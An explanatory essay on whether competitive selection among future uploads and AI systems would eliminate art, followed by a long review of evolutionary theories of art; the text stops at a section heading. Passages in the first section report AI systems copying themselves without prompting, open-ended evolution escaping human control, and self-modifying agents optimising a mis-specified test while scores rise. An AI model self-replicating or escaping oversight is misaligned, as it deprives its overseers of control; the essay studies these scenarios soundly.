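# Would competition among our descendants do away with art, and would that be a loss?

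## What is the worry about art and future competition?

Every known human culture has art, including music, pictures, stories, dance, ornament, and other things and performances made largely for how they look, sound or read. Art takes a great deal of time and money, and it doesn't feed or shelter anyone. Evolutionary theorists have offered several explanations for why people make it. Art may be a costly signal, a display that reliably shows a hidden quality because only those who have the quality can manage the display. It may be the result of runaway selection, in which a taste and the ornament it favours strengthen each other without the ornament showing anything useful. Or it may be a by-product (also called a "spandrel"), a trait that selection never favoured for itself but that came along with traits it did favour.

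Those theories are about the past. Since the 1990s, a few economists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked what would happen to human tastes if our descendants had to compete much harder than we do. "Descendants" here means any future minds that come from present humans or their work. They could be biological people, artificial minds, or uploads, which are minds that run on computers by copying the workings of particular human brains.

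In its simplest form, the worry is that minds that make no art will outcompete those that do. Art uses up time, energy and materials. A mind that puts these into earning, building or copying itself instead will, other things equal, end up with more resources and more copies of itself. After long enough, most minds will make no art, and they may not miss it.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, illustrated this worry with a fable about rats. The first rats on a rich, empty island lounge about, eat, and compose great works of art. Each has a dozen children, and within a couple of generations the island holds ten thousand rats and can feed no more. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time scrounging for food, and the rats who go on composing die out. This can happen even if no rat dislikes art. The fable does depend on the island filling up, since art was safe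 while food was plentiful. Alexander accepted that spare resources, physical limits and coordination all restrain such competition in the real world, but he expected technology to weaken each of them.

### Three different losses

"Art would disappear" can mean that our descendants stop making art, that they lose the capacity to enjoy beauty, or that beautiful things cease to exist. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these meanings. The word "aesthetic" adds to the confusion because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), people now apply it to objects, to the judgments and attitudes we bring to them, to the experiences they give us, and to a type of value.

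Our descendants could make less art and still enjoy it. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) forecast something close to this for a society of uploads, which Hanson calls "ems". Hanson thinks ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity entirely, because brains are too complicated to redesign freely. They are more likely to become less inclined toward some activities, such as art, sex and parenting. In Hanson's forecast, ems still spend their leisure in spectacularly beautiful virtual surroundings, while the physical objects around them look harsh and functional. Such a population might rely on old recordings for a long time, but if its members still liked music, they could start making it again when life got easier.

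Losing the capacity for enjoyment is harder to reverse, because nobody would be left who wanted it back. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that the beauty of a thing results from its structure, and that we must grasp the structure before an "internal sense" can perceive the beauty. If that is right, a mind could grasp the structure without perceiving the beauty. It might follow every modulation in a sonata, predict which bars would move a human listener, and feel nothing. It might even compose sonatas, for customers or to win someone over. Such a mind would be at no competitive disadvantage unless the enjoyment itself were useful.

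The disappearance of beautiful things is a separate matter, partly because many of them are not art. Aesthetic value, the worth something has through its beauty, expressiveness or form, belongs to landscapes as well as to paintings. Mountains could outlast everyone who admired them, and a civilisation of devoted music lovers could turn every mountain into computer hardware. How bad it is for a beautiful valley to have no one left to see it depends partly on whether aesthetic realism is true. This is the view that some things are beautiful whatever anyone thinks or feels about them.

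### How selection would act on minds that copy themselves

In competitive selection, kinds of mind that gain resources or copies faster come to make up more of the population. This requires that minds differ, that their differences pass from one generation to the next, and that some kinds multiply faster than others. Uploads would meet all three conditions, and Hanson (1994) worked through the steps in *If Uploads Come First*.

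Hanson argues that engineers could upload a brain without understanding how it thinks. They would need a good enough model of each small unit, such as a synapse or a cell, and a record of how the units connect. They could then run the whole thing on a computer, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing how it works. Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that the upload would therefore inherit the original person's desires, including those that no longer serve any purpose. So uploads would start out liking art about as much as we do, but who multiplies would change.

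Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She has no strong feelings about having more of herself around, so she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and if necessary it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Any upload who reasons this way will keep copying herself until pay falls to the lowest level she will accept. At that point, contract lawyers in general earn little more than that, many of the previous ones are out of work, and a large fraction of those remaining are copies of her. Lenders speed this up because they look for the borrowers most likely to repay, who are capable people content with very little.

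Hanson expected that, over many rounds of copying, lineages would give up "frills" that take more from long-term productivity than they add. Art is the obvious candidate, though Hanson did not name it. But Hanson counted leisure among the things a lineage might sensibly invest in. An evening of music that improves the next day's work is not a frill in this sense, so the strength of the worry depends largely on how much art has this kind of benefit.

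Much of the change could come at the start. Hanson told Horgan that most ems would descend from a few hundred highly productive humans. If those humans happened to be workaholics who cared little for music, average taste would shift at once, before any em had changed.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out a standard result called the Price equation, which splits the change in the average of any trait into two terms. The first is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, or how far those with more of the trait tend to have more or fewer offspring than average. The second is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents.

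Let the trait be the share of resources that a mind spends on art. Suppose half the population spends a tenth and the other half spends nothing, and each mind makes copies in proportion to what it has left. Suppose also that the copies are exact, so the second term is zero. The average share falls from 5% to about 4.7% in one generation. The art-makers are about a quarter of the population after ten generations and about half of one percent after fifty, though no individual has lost interest in art. This result depends on the assumption that art brings in no resources. If art brought in more than it used, the covariance would be positive and art would spread.

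When artificial minds design their successors, the difference between parent and offspring can no longer be set to zero, because a child may have little in common with its parent. In Harris's model, people still decide which programs get computing power, so an AI's "fitness" is the amount of computing that people allot to its descendants. Harris shows that fitness in this model need not rise over time. It does converge on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. This leaves more room for art than the upload case does, because a designer that cares for music could build the same liking into its successors, and people could go on funding systems that make things they enjoy.

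How long people control copying therefore matters a great deal. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and humans gradually lose control. The worry about art mostly concerns ecosystem scenarios, but breeders could also eliminate art by accident if they rewarded finished tasks and checked for nothing else.

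The competitor could be a group rather than a single mind. Copies of an AI share their weights (the numbers that determine how a trained network behaves) and the machines they run on, so one fault can affect them all at once, as *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that selection could favour groups of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Art in such a group would have to serve the group's growth.

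### Why it could be fast

The world has changed faster than natural selection could adapt human tastes to it. Hanson notes that the last few centuries of growing wealth span only about a dozen generations. Uploads would remove this lag, because each copy starts as an adult who is ready to work. Values would also pass far more faithfully from original to copy than from parent to child, so outside ideas would have less chance to interfere.

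Artificial minds could evolve even faster. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that the number of generations matters more for evolution than the number of years, and that several AI generations might pass in a few minutes. At that rate, millions or billions could pass within one human lifetime. AIs could also copy their own code and edit any part of it.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, used a mathematical model to compare how quickly populations adapt after the environment changes and their inherited behaviour no longer suits it. They measured the number of generations a population needs to recover most of its lost growth. Under plain Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, and recovery can take arbitrarily long if the well-adapted type is rare enough at the start. If individuals can learn and pass on what they learn,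 recovery no longer depends on that rare type. Adaptation is fastest when agents also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, provided that learning works well enough.

Among uploads that are copied exactly, as in the Darwinian case, a type with little interest in art has to exist already before it can spread. A mind that can edit itself could instead remove its liking for music in an afternoon because a rival had done so and was pulling ahead. Lo and Zhao add a result that is also relevant to breeders. If the test that agents use to rate their variants measures the wrong thing, more searching leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. A taste could disappear this way even if it were no handicap outside the test.

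Researchers disagree about how close any of this is. Nobody has uploaded a human brain, but some AI agents already rewrite their own code and keep the successful changes, and Lo and Zhao describe several. In a published commentary, Boudry agreed with Müller and colleagues that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but thought they had overstated how near it is. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, but granted that this is not yet a result of evolution. When the competition starts matters less for art than how long it lasts and how little slack it leaves.

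### A prediction and a judgment

The worry raises two questions that call for different kinds of evidence. Whether selection would remove art is a matter of prediction, and biology, economics and the behaviour of living animals are all relevant to it. Biology alone cannot settle the second question, which is whether losing art would matter to people who understood why they care about it.

Alexander connected art and future competition most plainly in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an Astral Codex Ten essay on whether humans should accept AIs as their successors. In the hopeful story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and make art that we could no more understand than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In the grim one, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and makes no art. Even that machine would study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips, but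 nothing guarantees that an AI would make art. Alexander suggests that if art comes mostly from signalling drives, AIs that relate differently to individuality might not have it. Music looks to Alexander like a by-product of how human brains work. Either art or music might be "selected out" of an AI that its makers had ruthlessly optimised for one goal.

This is a conditional claim about two disputed theories, and it covers more than one way of ending up without art. An AI built from scratch might never have the drive to make art, whereas an upload would start with that drive and have to lose it. The second prediction needs its own support. Hanson offers some, arguing that uploads would still show off their abilities and loyalties, but less than we do, because they would be poorer and know each other better. The part of the claim that treats art as a spandrel is weaker for uploads. If music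 is a by-product of abilities that a working mind needs, selection for those abilities will also preserve music until somebody finds a way to separate them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more general version of the prediction, in which competition displaces "eudaemonic agents", minds that keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake even though this makes them somewhat less competitive. One possible defence is a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-making power. That power might be a government, an alliance or an enforced shared code.

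Alexander mostly takes for granted that losing art would be bad. His essay lists it beside consciousness and individuality as something to hope our successors have. But the theory that people make art to impress one another can make the loss look both likely and less serious. If the theory is right, we should expect less art among minds with nobody to impress, and a sceptic will ask why anyone should grieve over the end of a contest. The sceptic is making a debunking argument, which appeals to the genealogy of a value, the causal history of why we hold it. The sceptic concludes that the value is unjustified because that history had nothing to do with whether it is correct. One way to test the argument is to ask what people would want under idealized reflection, if they knew the relevant facts and had thought clearly about them for long enough. They might decide that they had only ever cared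 about the contest, or they might find that they still wanted art.

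## Did art evolve as a costly signal?

If competition would remove art from our descendants, it should already have done so among our ancestors. The oldest explanation of why it didn't is sexual selection, which Charles Darwin set out in 1871. Many animals have ornaments that use energy and attract predators, so selection for survival can't explain them. But an animal must also mate to leave offspring, so if peahens prefer males with showy tails, such tails can spread even though they shorten their owners' lives. Darwin thought fights between rivals mostly produce weapons, such as horns, and mate choice mostly produces ornaments.

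Darwin believed that human music and self-decoration also began through mate choice. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, doubted that females' taste could shape males in this way. *Another Darwinian Aesthetics* (Wilson 2016) recounts his comparison with a suitor who curls his hair and trims his moustache. The young woman enjoys the effect, but she doesn't choose him for it. Wallace attributed bright plumage to the male's surplus vigour, and thought natural selection was too harsh for taste to have much influence.

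Those who sided with Wallace had trouble explaining art. In 1897 the art theorist Ernst Grosse reasoned that if art were purposeless, selection would long ago have replaced the peoples who made it with more practical ones. This is Alexander's fable of the rats applied to the past. Since the artistic peoples had survived, Grosse concluded that art must be useful to them.

### The cost that keeps a display honest

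The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a female can judge a male's quality by his ornament because the ornament is a burden. He called this the handicap principle. A sick peacock can't grow a large, well-kept tail, and if he could, he would have trouble escaping a tiger while dragging it. If an ornament weren't a burden, weak males could easily grow it too, and females would do better to ignore it.

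In 1990 Alan Grafen stated the condition more exactly. A costly display is a reliable signal of ability only if an extra unit of it harms a less able individual more than an able one.

Suppose being taken for able is worth 10, in offspring, money or whatever else is at stake. For each unit of display, an able individual gives up 1 and a less able one gives up 3. Observers treat anyone who reaches a certain level of display as able. The less able will bluff if three times that level is less than 10, so the level has to be above 3.33 to deter them. The able will display only if the level is below 10.

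| Level of display required | Net gain to the able | Net gain to a less able bluffer | Who displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 8 | 4 | Both, so the display is uninformative |
| 4 units | 6 | −2 | Only the able |
| 12 units | −2 | −26 | Nobody |

Any level of display between 3.33 and 10 separates the able from the less able. The lowest such level costs the able about 3.33 and leaves them with a net gain of 6.67, while the less able display nothing. If each unit of display cost both groups the same, no level would separate them, because any level that deterred the less able would also deter the able.

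The gap between the two costs matters more than the total. If bluffing cost 30 a unit instead of 3, a third of a unit would be enough to separate the two kinds, at a cost to the able of only about 0.33. So an honest signal can cost the able very little. The time and money people put into art don't by themselves make it such a signal, and a pianist who plays a hard piece with little effort may be sending a very informative one.

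### Miller's case for art as courtship

In *Aesthetic fitness*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2001) applied this reasoning to art, arguing that artistic skill is a "fitness indicator", a trait that reveals how healthy, capable and genetically sound its owner is. Our taste in art would then have evolved as a way of choosing mates.

The argument begins with signs that art is an adaptation. People make it everywhere, they enjoy it, they learn it fairly easily, and it takes them time and effort. Art also has a maker and an audience, which makes it a signal in the biologist's sense. Animals signal to beg for food, threaten rivals, warn relatives and attract mates, and courtship produces the most complex and beautiful of these signals. Miller concludes that courtship is the most likely original function of art. Much of the argument depends on this last step, which is based on a resemblance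 between art and courtship signals.

Bowerbirds make the resemblance more convincing. There are 18 species in New Guinea and Australia, and the males build structures used only for courtship. The golden bowerbird is nine inches long and builds a roofed, gazebo-like bower up to nine feet high. Males decorate their bowers with berries, shells and flowers, sort them by colour, and replace them when they fade. The best builders may mate with ten females in a day and the worst with none, and a male needs several years of practice to build well. Miller also cites a comparison of ten bowerbird species with four related or similar birds, in which bower complexity correlated at about 0.8 with relative brain size. Bowerbirds thus show that mate choice can produce skilled building and a discerning audience, but not that it did so in humans.

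Miller argues that a female can learn about a male's genes from what he makes because skilled behaviour is easy to disrupt. A brain depends on a great many genes, so harmful mutations are likely to affect what it can do. Miller cites an estimate that each of our ancestors over the last several million years carried on average 1.6 new harmful mutations that affected the body. A difficult performance can turn small differences in health or genetic quality into large, visible ones. Little inherited variation in a trait is commonly taken as a sign of an adaptation, because selection for survival usually removes it, but a good indicator must vary a lot. Miller therefore expects people to differ widely in artistic ability, partly for genetic reasons, and expects the ability to correlate with intelligence.

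On this theory, we find things beautiful largely because they are hard to make. Miller uses it to explain the old admiration for regular patterns, smooth surfaces and accurate likenesses, all of which are easy to check and were once hard to produce. The theory also suggests why artists lost interest in exact likeness after photography arrived. The camera made a likeness almost as easy for the less able to produce as for the able, so likenesses no longer showed who was more able.

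Miller's theory can be true even if artists aren't thinking about sex, openly or secretly. A peacock needn't know what his tail is for, and a painter may want money, fame or the glory of God. The theory also allows both men and women to make art and to judge it. Both sexes are choosy in species that form lasting pairs, so both can evolve ornaments.

### What the tests have found

Miller drew 34 predictions from the theory and allowed that some could fail. This makes the theory hard to refute with any single result, but several predictions are quite specific. For example, skilled artists should be more attractive as partners and should have more children where people don't use contraception.

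The peacock's tail is the textbook example of the handicap principle, but the evidence for it is mixed. Miller relied on research from 1994 that linked a larger tail to better health and better genes. Wilson cites a Japanese team that watched peafowl for eight years, found little variation among the males' tails, and suspected that females were choosing mates on some other basis. The team also concluded that the tail doesn't reliably reflect a male's condition. These findings weaken any argument that goes directly from peacocks' tails to human art, though they don't refute the handicap principle.

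Several studies of people favour the theory. Poets and painters of both sexes reported more sexual partners than people in other occupations, according to the review *The sexual selection of creativity*. This correlation is hard to interpret, because artists may also live differently from other people. Another experiment tested the effect of skill more directly. Men and women looked at faces of the opposite sex while hearing musical improvisations of three levels of quality. *How music-induced emotions affect sexual attraction* reports that better playing raised most of their ratings of the person as a partner, but that the attractiveness of the face had a much larger effect. *Evolution of Artistic and Athletic Propensities* reports that, among married couples, a factor combining being artistic with being intelligent accounted for 4.5% of the variance in what people wanted from a partner,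 compared with 16% for being kind and considerate.

In another experiment, women more often accepted a man's Facebook friend request when his profile picture showed him holding a guitar. But the researchers used pictures of only one man, and each woman saw only one version. *How being perceived to be an artist boosts feelings of attraction* (Wassiliwizky, Wontorra and Ullén, 2023) reports a broader test, with predictions registered in advance. Eighty people in Germany rated photographs of 190 musicians, visual artists and people in ordinary jobs. The raters saw each person twice, about a month apart, once as a face alone and once with an instrument, a paintbrush, a uniform or some other sign of an occupation.

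Almost everyone looked more attractive when the picture showed their occupation, but musicians gained about 1.2 points less than people in ordinary jobs on a 100-point scale. Visual artists gained no more in attractiveness than ordinary workers, though they gained more in how interesting they seemed. The effect was no stronger when people rated the opposite sex. Yet the same participants said artists were more attractive than other people when Wassiliwizky and colleagues asked them directly.

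So the advantage of holding a guitar did not appear with a larger set of people and instruments, and what people say about artists is a poor guide to how they respond to them. But Miller's theory is about skill, and the photographs showed people's occupations, not how well they played. The improvisation experiment is more relevant, and its result mildly supported the theory.

Studies that count children bear more directly on evolution. The largest covered more than 10,000 twins and found no significant link between musical ability and mating success. Among men, musical achievement correlated with number of children at 0.09, which would account for less than 1% of the variation. Modern contraception may hide whatever effect once existed, so societies with natural fertility are a better test.

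*Testing the art as adaptation hypothesis through artistic practice and reproductive success* (Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test among the Asmat and Kamoro, two peoples of Indonesian Papua famous for their woodcarving. The researchers interviewed 231 men. The 101 carvers had an average of 4.45 children and the other 130 had 3.64. After the researchers adjusted for age, the carvers still had about 0.6 more. But the carvers also scored higher on conscientiousness and creativity, and once the researchers controlled for these traits and for manual coordination, carvers had no more children than the other men. The original link also fell just short of statistical significance when they allowed for the number of children levelling off after about the age of 40.

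If women learned about a man's diligence and inventiveness from his carvings, the carvings should have made some difference to family size even among equally diligent and inventive men. The result fits better with the idea that diligent, inventive men tend both to become carvers and to have larger families. But Sorokowski and colleagues classed every self-described carver as an artist, regardless of skill. They also measured creativity by how many uses for a stone a man could name in 30 seconds, and Wilson considers tests of this kind irrelevant to the ability to shape a pot or sing in tune. An earlier study in Papua found that more creative men had fewer children.

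### Beauty that need signal nothing

Sexual selection can favour a trait that carries no useful information about its owner. Darwin supposed that females simply liked certain colours and sounds, and in 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher explained how such a preference could spread. If some females happen to prefer long tails, they mate with long-tailed males, and their sons tend to inherit the tail and their daughters the preference. As the preference becomes more common, long-tailed sons find more mates, so the genes for liking long tails spread along with the genes for growing them. A female with the preference therefore benefits by having attractive sons, even if tail length is unrelated to health. This process is called runaway selection, and it can continue until the danger of a longer tail outweighs its advantage in attracting mates.

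The ornithologist Richard Prum, whose work Wilson draws on, argues that biologists should make this their null hypothesis, the assumption they keep until evidence counts against it. He thinks they shouldn't presume that every ornament advertises good genes just because they can't prove otherwise. He points out that flowers vary much more than roots, which only have to collect water. If there were one best way to attract bees, flowers should have converged on it. Miller also uses the phrase "null hypothesis", but for the theory that art evolved for courtship as a costly indicator, so he and Prum disagree partly about which side has the burden of proof.

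An indicator should get worse when its owner is ill, hungry or has poor genes, whereas a runaway ornament need only appeal to mates. Runaway selection also makes it less surprising that tastes differ so much between populations. Miller explains the variety of human styles differently: people apply the same admiration for skill to whatever materials and rules their culture provides. That explanation fits a Persian carpet, which takes great skill to make, better than a folk song that any child can sing.

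Wilson applies Prum's pattern to human art. Makers try something new, audiences judge it, and both the works and the tastes change as a result. But unlike a peacock, which doesn't have to assess its own tail, a potter has to judge the pot while shaping it. Taste must therefore come before skill or develop with it, and Wilson complains that Miller's theory focuses on making art and neglects the taste for it.

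Wilson thinks the most likely source of taste is sensory bias, the nervous system's tendency to respond to certain colours and shapes even before any creature has evolved them. For example, in a mannikin species where both sexes are drab, females in experiments preferred males wearing a red feather. On this view, humans discovered preferences they already had and learned to satisfy them. Wilson therefore doesn't conclude that runaway selection produced human art, though it may well have produced much birdsong.

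People obviously use art to attract partners, sometimes successfully. Wilson distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that artistic ability grew over many generations because more artistic men left more children. That claim requires the relevant abilities to be heritable and artistic men to have had more mates. Yet marriages arranged between families appear to go back at least 50,000 years, and the families were probably more interested in kinship, alliances and rank than in artistic skill. Miller observes that men have produced about ten times as many public works as women, mostly in their early adult years. Wilson replies that this reflects schools and the division of labour in recent societies, and finds no general male dominance in the crafts of hunter-gatherers and nomads. Wilson accepts that the stronger claim could still be true.

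### Good genes or prestige

The idea that art advertises good genes is the least supported version of the theory. *The Peacock Fallacy* (Mendoza Straffon, 2021, *Frontiers in Psychology*) reviews this version and proposes an older alternative. In 1899 the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that the rich spend lavishly on things of little practical use because this displays their standing. Mendoza Straffon regards the handicap principle as Veblen's idea applied to biology, with genes in place of wealth, and objects to biologists using that version to explain human society.

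The argument depends on what a person gains by choosing a good mate. The benefits can be direct, such as food, protection, status and help with children, or indirect, in the form of better genes for the children. Peacocks contribute nothing after mating, so a peahen can gain little from her choice except genes. Human fathers usually do contribute, and Mendoza Straffon argues that studies across many cultures mostly find that people choose partners for resources, care, health and status. Parents who arrange marriages care less about looks than about whether the candidate works hard and comes from a good family.

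Hunting provides a parallel. In some foraging societies, good hunters have high status and more children than other men, which researchers took as evidence that hunting advertises good genes. But the children of good hunters were not especially likely to survive, whereas children of prestigious men with access to resources were. This counts against good genes as the explanation, since good genes should also improve the children's survival. Mendoza Straffon concludes that good hunters have no real advantage in fitness, but a man who has more children with the same chance of survival will still leave more descendants.

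Mendoza Straffon rereads an earlier study of visual artists in the same way. The researchers expected creativity to attract partners, but people valued artistic success, which the study measured as social status. The courtship theory also doesn't easily explain why children begin making art long before they seek mates, why women are as productive as men, or why the critics and dealers who decide on artistic success have mostly been men. The earliest art was probably meant for relatives and allies.

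If art displays prestige, the person who owns it may benefit more than the person who made it. To test this, Sorokowski, Luty and colleagues (2024), in *The Collector Hypothesis*, described two men of the same age to 180 Asmat and Kamoro people. Both men had many carvings, but one had made his and the other had acquired them. Of the 76 women, 55 said they would rather marry the collector, and 65 thought he had the higher status. Nearly all of the 104 men agreed about the collector's status and expected him to have more success with women, but only 54 expected him to have more children.

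These were opinions about imaginary men, and the interviewers didn't ask how a carver would compare with a man who had no carvings. Still, the women's answers fit poorly with Miller's view. A collector's carvings aren't evidence of his own skill, so if women had been looking mainly for skill, most of them should have preferred the carver. The answers make sense if carvings display wealth. Grafen's condition can hold here too, since buying a statue is a smaller sacrifice for a rich man than for a poor one.

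The prestige account is also incomplete. Mendoza Straffon suggests that visual art began as personal ornament that advertised the wearer's identity, which would have made it easier to cooperate with allies and avoid fights with strangers. A badge can do this even if it takes few resources to make or wear. It is a costly signal only if outsiders would find it harder to wear or copy than members do, and Mendoza Straffon doesn't show that early ornaments met that condition.

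### Which parts of the theory survive

Grafen's logic still holds, because it depends only on differences in cost, and it applies equally to feathers, statues and university degrees. There is also good reason to think that people use art to judge a maker's patience and intelligence, or an owner's money and taste, and that they act on those judgments. But the studies so far give little support to the claim that art evolved because it advertised good genes to potential mates. The effects on attraction are small and inconsistent, and the apparent advantage in number of children disappeared in the one study that compared artists with other men in a population with natural fertility. Runaway selection remains possible, but the same evidence about mating and children counts against it in humans.

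Even the prestige account explains why people display art better than why they enjoy it. Someone who listens to music alone is not sending a signal, and the capacity to enjoy music may have a different origin.

Which version is right matters a good deal for our descendants. If art advertised genes to mates, uploads that reproduce by copying would have no use for it. If it advertises ability, wealth or reliability, they would still have customers, lenders and allies to impress. Art could then still be worth making, as long as it remained harder for the less able to produce and nobody found a more efficient way to prove the same qualities.

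## Is art a side effect of other abilities, or a way of binding groups?

Perhaps the enjoyment of music never had a use. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared traits of this kind to the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces that inevitably form where a dome rests on rounded arches. Each spandrel holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, which fits so well that a visitor might think the architect made the space to hold it. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the same mistake by dividing an animal into traits and inventing a use for each one.

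The heart is a simpler example. It evolved to pump blood, and its thump is a by-product. Doctors find the thump useful, but it isn't why we have hearts. In the same way, people can benefit from art even if art didn't evolve to benefit them. Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of music in credible signaling*, therefore call a trait an adaptation only if it is improbably well organised to solve a problem that affected reproduction.

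### Cheesecake for the ears

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for music as a by-product in *How the Mind Works* (1997). He suspected that music is "auditory cheesecake". Our ancestors evolved a taste for the sugar in ripe fruit and the fat in nuts and meat, and cheesecake combines the two in doses not found in nature. Music, he suggested, similarly stimulates several faculties that evolved for other purposes, including our ear for the melody of speech, our response to emotional cries, and our ability to pick one sound out of a noisy background. To pick out a voice, the ear has to group its many frequencies, which are in simple ratios, and harmony may please us because it makes this grouping unusually easy.

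Pinker claimed that the rest of our way of life would hardly change without music. The musicologist Patrick Savage objects, in Scientific American's *Traditional Music Shows Global Similarities in How We Sing*, that on this view music "could vanish from existence, and no one would care". That doesn't follow, because people can care a great deal about a pleasure that does nothing else for them.

The by-product view would be hard to defend if people had abilities that are used only for music and that other faculties can't explain. Mehr and colleagues list six facts that they think suggest people do. Song-like calls have evolved independently in birds, whales and other animals, so selection can produce them. Every society in a representative sample has music. Music has a complex structure, somewhat like grammar. Newborns respond to rhythm and melody. Some brain areas seem to specialise in music,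 and some people are tone-deaf but otherwise normal. Finally, the oldest flutes are at least 40,000 years old.

Most of this could be true of a by-product too. A side effect of hearing and speech should be ancient, emerge early in life and appear wherever people hear and speak. Even specialised brain tissue doesn't settle the question. Practised readers have a patch of cortex that responds to written words, and brain damage can destroy reading while sparing speech, yet writing is too recent for the brain to have evolved for it. Mehr and colleagues grant that no single item on their list is enough. One of them, the anthropologist Edward Hagen, says in Washington State University's *War songs and lullabies behind origins of music* that the cheesecake idea can't be completely dismissed, although it explains the evidence as a whole poorly.

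At least one musical ability, moving to a beat, may have begun as a side effect. *The Evolution of the Natural Desire for Music* (2026) mentions Snowball, a cockatoo that dances to the Backstreet Boys. Some birds can move to a beat but show no interest in doing so together in the wild. One proposal is that the ability came with vocal learning, the capacity to imitate new sounds, which parrots and humans share.

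Twins allow another test of whether liking music is just a mixture of good hearing and a general appetite for pleasure. If it were, the genes behind those two traits should explain the genetic differences in liking music. Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025), in *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, analysed questionnaires from 9,169 Swedish twins about their enjoyment of music. Scores correlated at 0.55 between identical twins and at 0.24 between fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The researchers estimated from this gap that genetic differences account for 54% of the variation in enjoyment. After they allowed for general sensitivity to rewards and for skill at telling melodies, pitches and rhythms apart, genetic differences still accounted for 38% of the variation, so about 70% of the genetic influence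 on enjoying music is separate from both traits.

This counts against the crudest version of the cheesecake theory. But the study didn't measure responses to speech melody or emotional cries, which were also on Pinker's list of faculties. High heritability also doesn't show that a trait is an adaptation, since it describes only the differences between people. Other twin research partly supports Pinker. *The role of Big Five personality domains and facets in musical sensibility* cites evidence that some of the same genetic influences affect intelligence, musical timing and the ability to tell sounds apart. Selection for intelligence could then produce some musical ability as a side effect.

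### Stories as practice

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in 2001 that the benefit of art goes to the person who enjoys it. A kitten that pounces on string is practising skills it will need for hunting. Human abilities also have to be developed through practice before they are useful. Because the reward comes much later, something has to make the practice attractive at the time, and they proposed that aesthetic pleasure does this. On their account, we find a thing beautiful when it has features that, in our ancestors' environment, made it worth prolonged attention even without a practical reason.

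Fiction puzzled Tooby and Cosmides because acting on false information is dangerous, yet people everywhere seek out stories they know to be untrue. They noticed that a frightening play speeds up the heart but doesn't make the audience run for the doors. Apparently people can respond emotionally to a story without treating its events as real when they form beliefs or make plans. Tooby and Cosmides doubted that such a useful ability arose by accident. It lets a child learn how betrayal feels, and what people do about it, without being betrayed herself. Pinker also thought stories might be useful in roughly this way, though he denied that music was.

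If they are right, stories should make listeners better at something, whereas on a signalling theory the storyteller has most to gain. In 2018 David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined 14 experiments that compared reading fiction with reading non-fiction or nothing. The fiction readers did better on tests of understanding other people, by about 0.15 of a standard deviation. That is a small effect, though a short spell of reading is a weak test of what a childhood full of stories could do. The result is also compatible with the by-product view, since a pleasure that evolved by accident could still teach people something.

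### Lullabies and ceremonies

Ellen Dissanayake traces the arts to the way mothers play with babies. Mothers simplify, repeat and exaggerate ordinary speech, looks and gestures, and they tease the baby by delaying what it expects. Dissanayake argues that this play strengthened the attachment that helpless infants depended on to survive. People later used the same devices in ceremonies, where song, dance and decoration calmed them when they faced illness or a failed hunt and drew them together. She calls this "making special". Her theory covers carved and painted objects as well as music, so it is broader than most competing theories.

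Her theory implies that these devices should appear in both infant care and ritual across the world, and the evidence is good for song. Mehr and colleagues report that songs for infants appeared in every society in one sample of field recordings. According to Harvard University's *Songs in the key of humanity*, listeners around the world could recognise lullabies, dance songs and healing songs from 14-second clips of unfamiliar music. The Northern Aché of Paraguay are an exception, as they appear to have lost both dancing and lullabies.

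Mehr and colleagues explain the same lullabies by a conflict of interest between mother and child. A mother is equally related to all her children, but each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so it wants more of her attention than it is in her genetic interest to give. The baby also can't easily tell whether it has her attention, because she may be holding it while thinking of something else. Singing is better evidence, because she can't chat to another adult while singing, and she can't adjust the song to the baby's mood without watching the baby.

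This theory makes a prediction that Dissanayake's doesn't. A mother's other children may have a different father, so the genes a child gets from its father should make it demand more of her care than the genes it gets from her. In Prader-Willi syndrome, certain genes from the father are missing or inactive, and the babies suck weakly and sleep a lot. In Angelman syndrome, the loss is on the mother's side, and the babies feed greedily, sleep less and smile more. If song satisfies a demand for attention, it should relax people with Prader-Willi syndrome more than usual and people with Angelman syndrome less. Mehr, Krasnow and their co-workers found both patterns in studies published in 2017 and 2019. Few theories of art pass such a specific test, but both syndromes also affect development in many other ways, which could influence how people respond to music.

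### Does music unite a group or advertise it?

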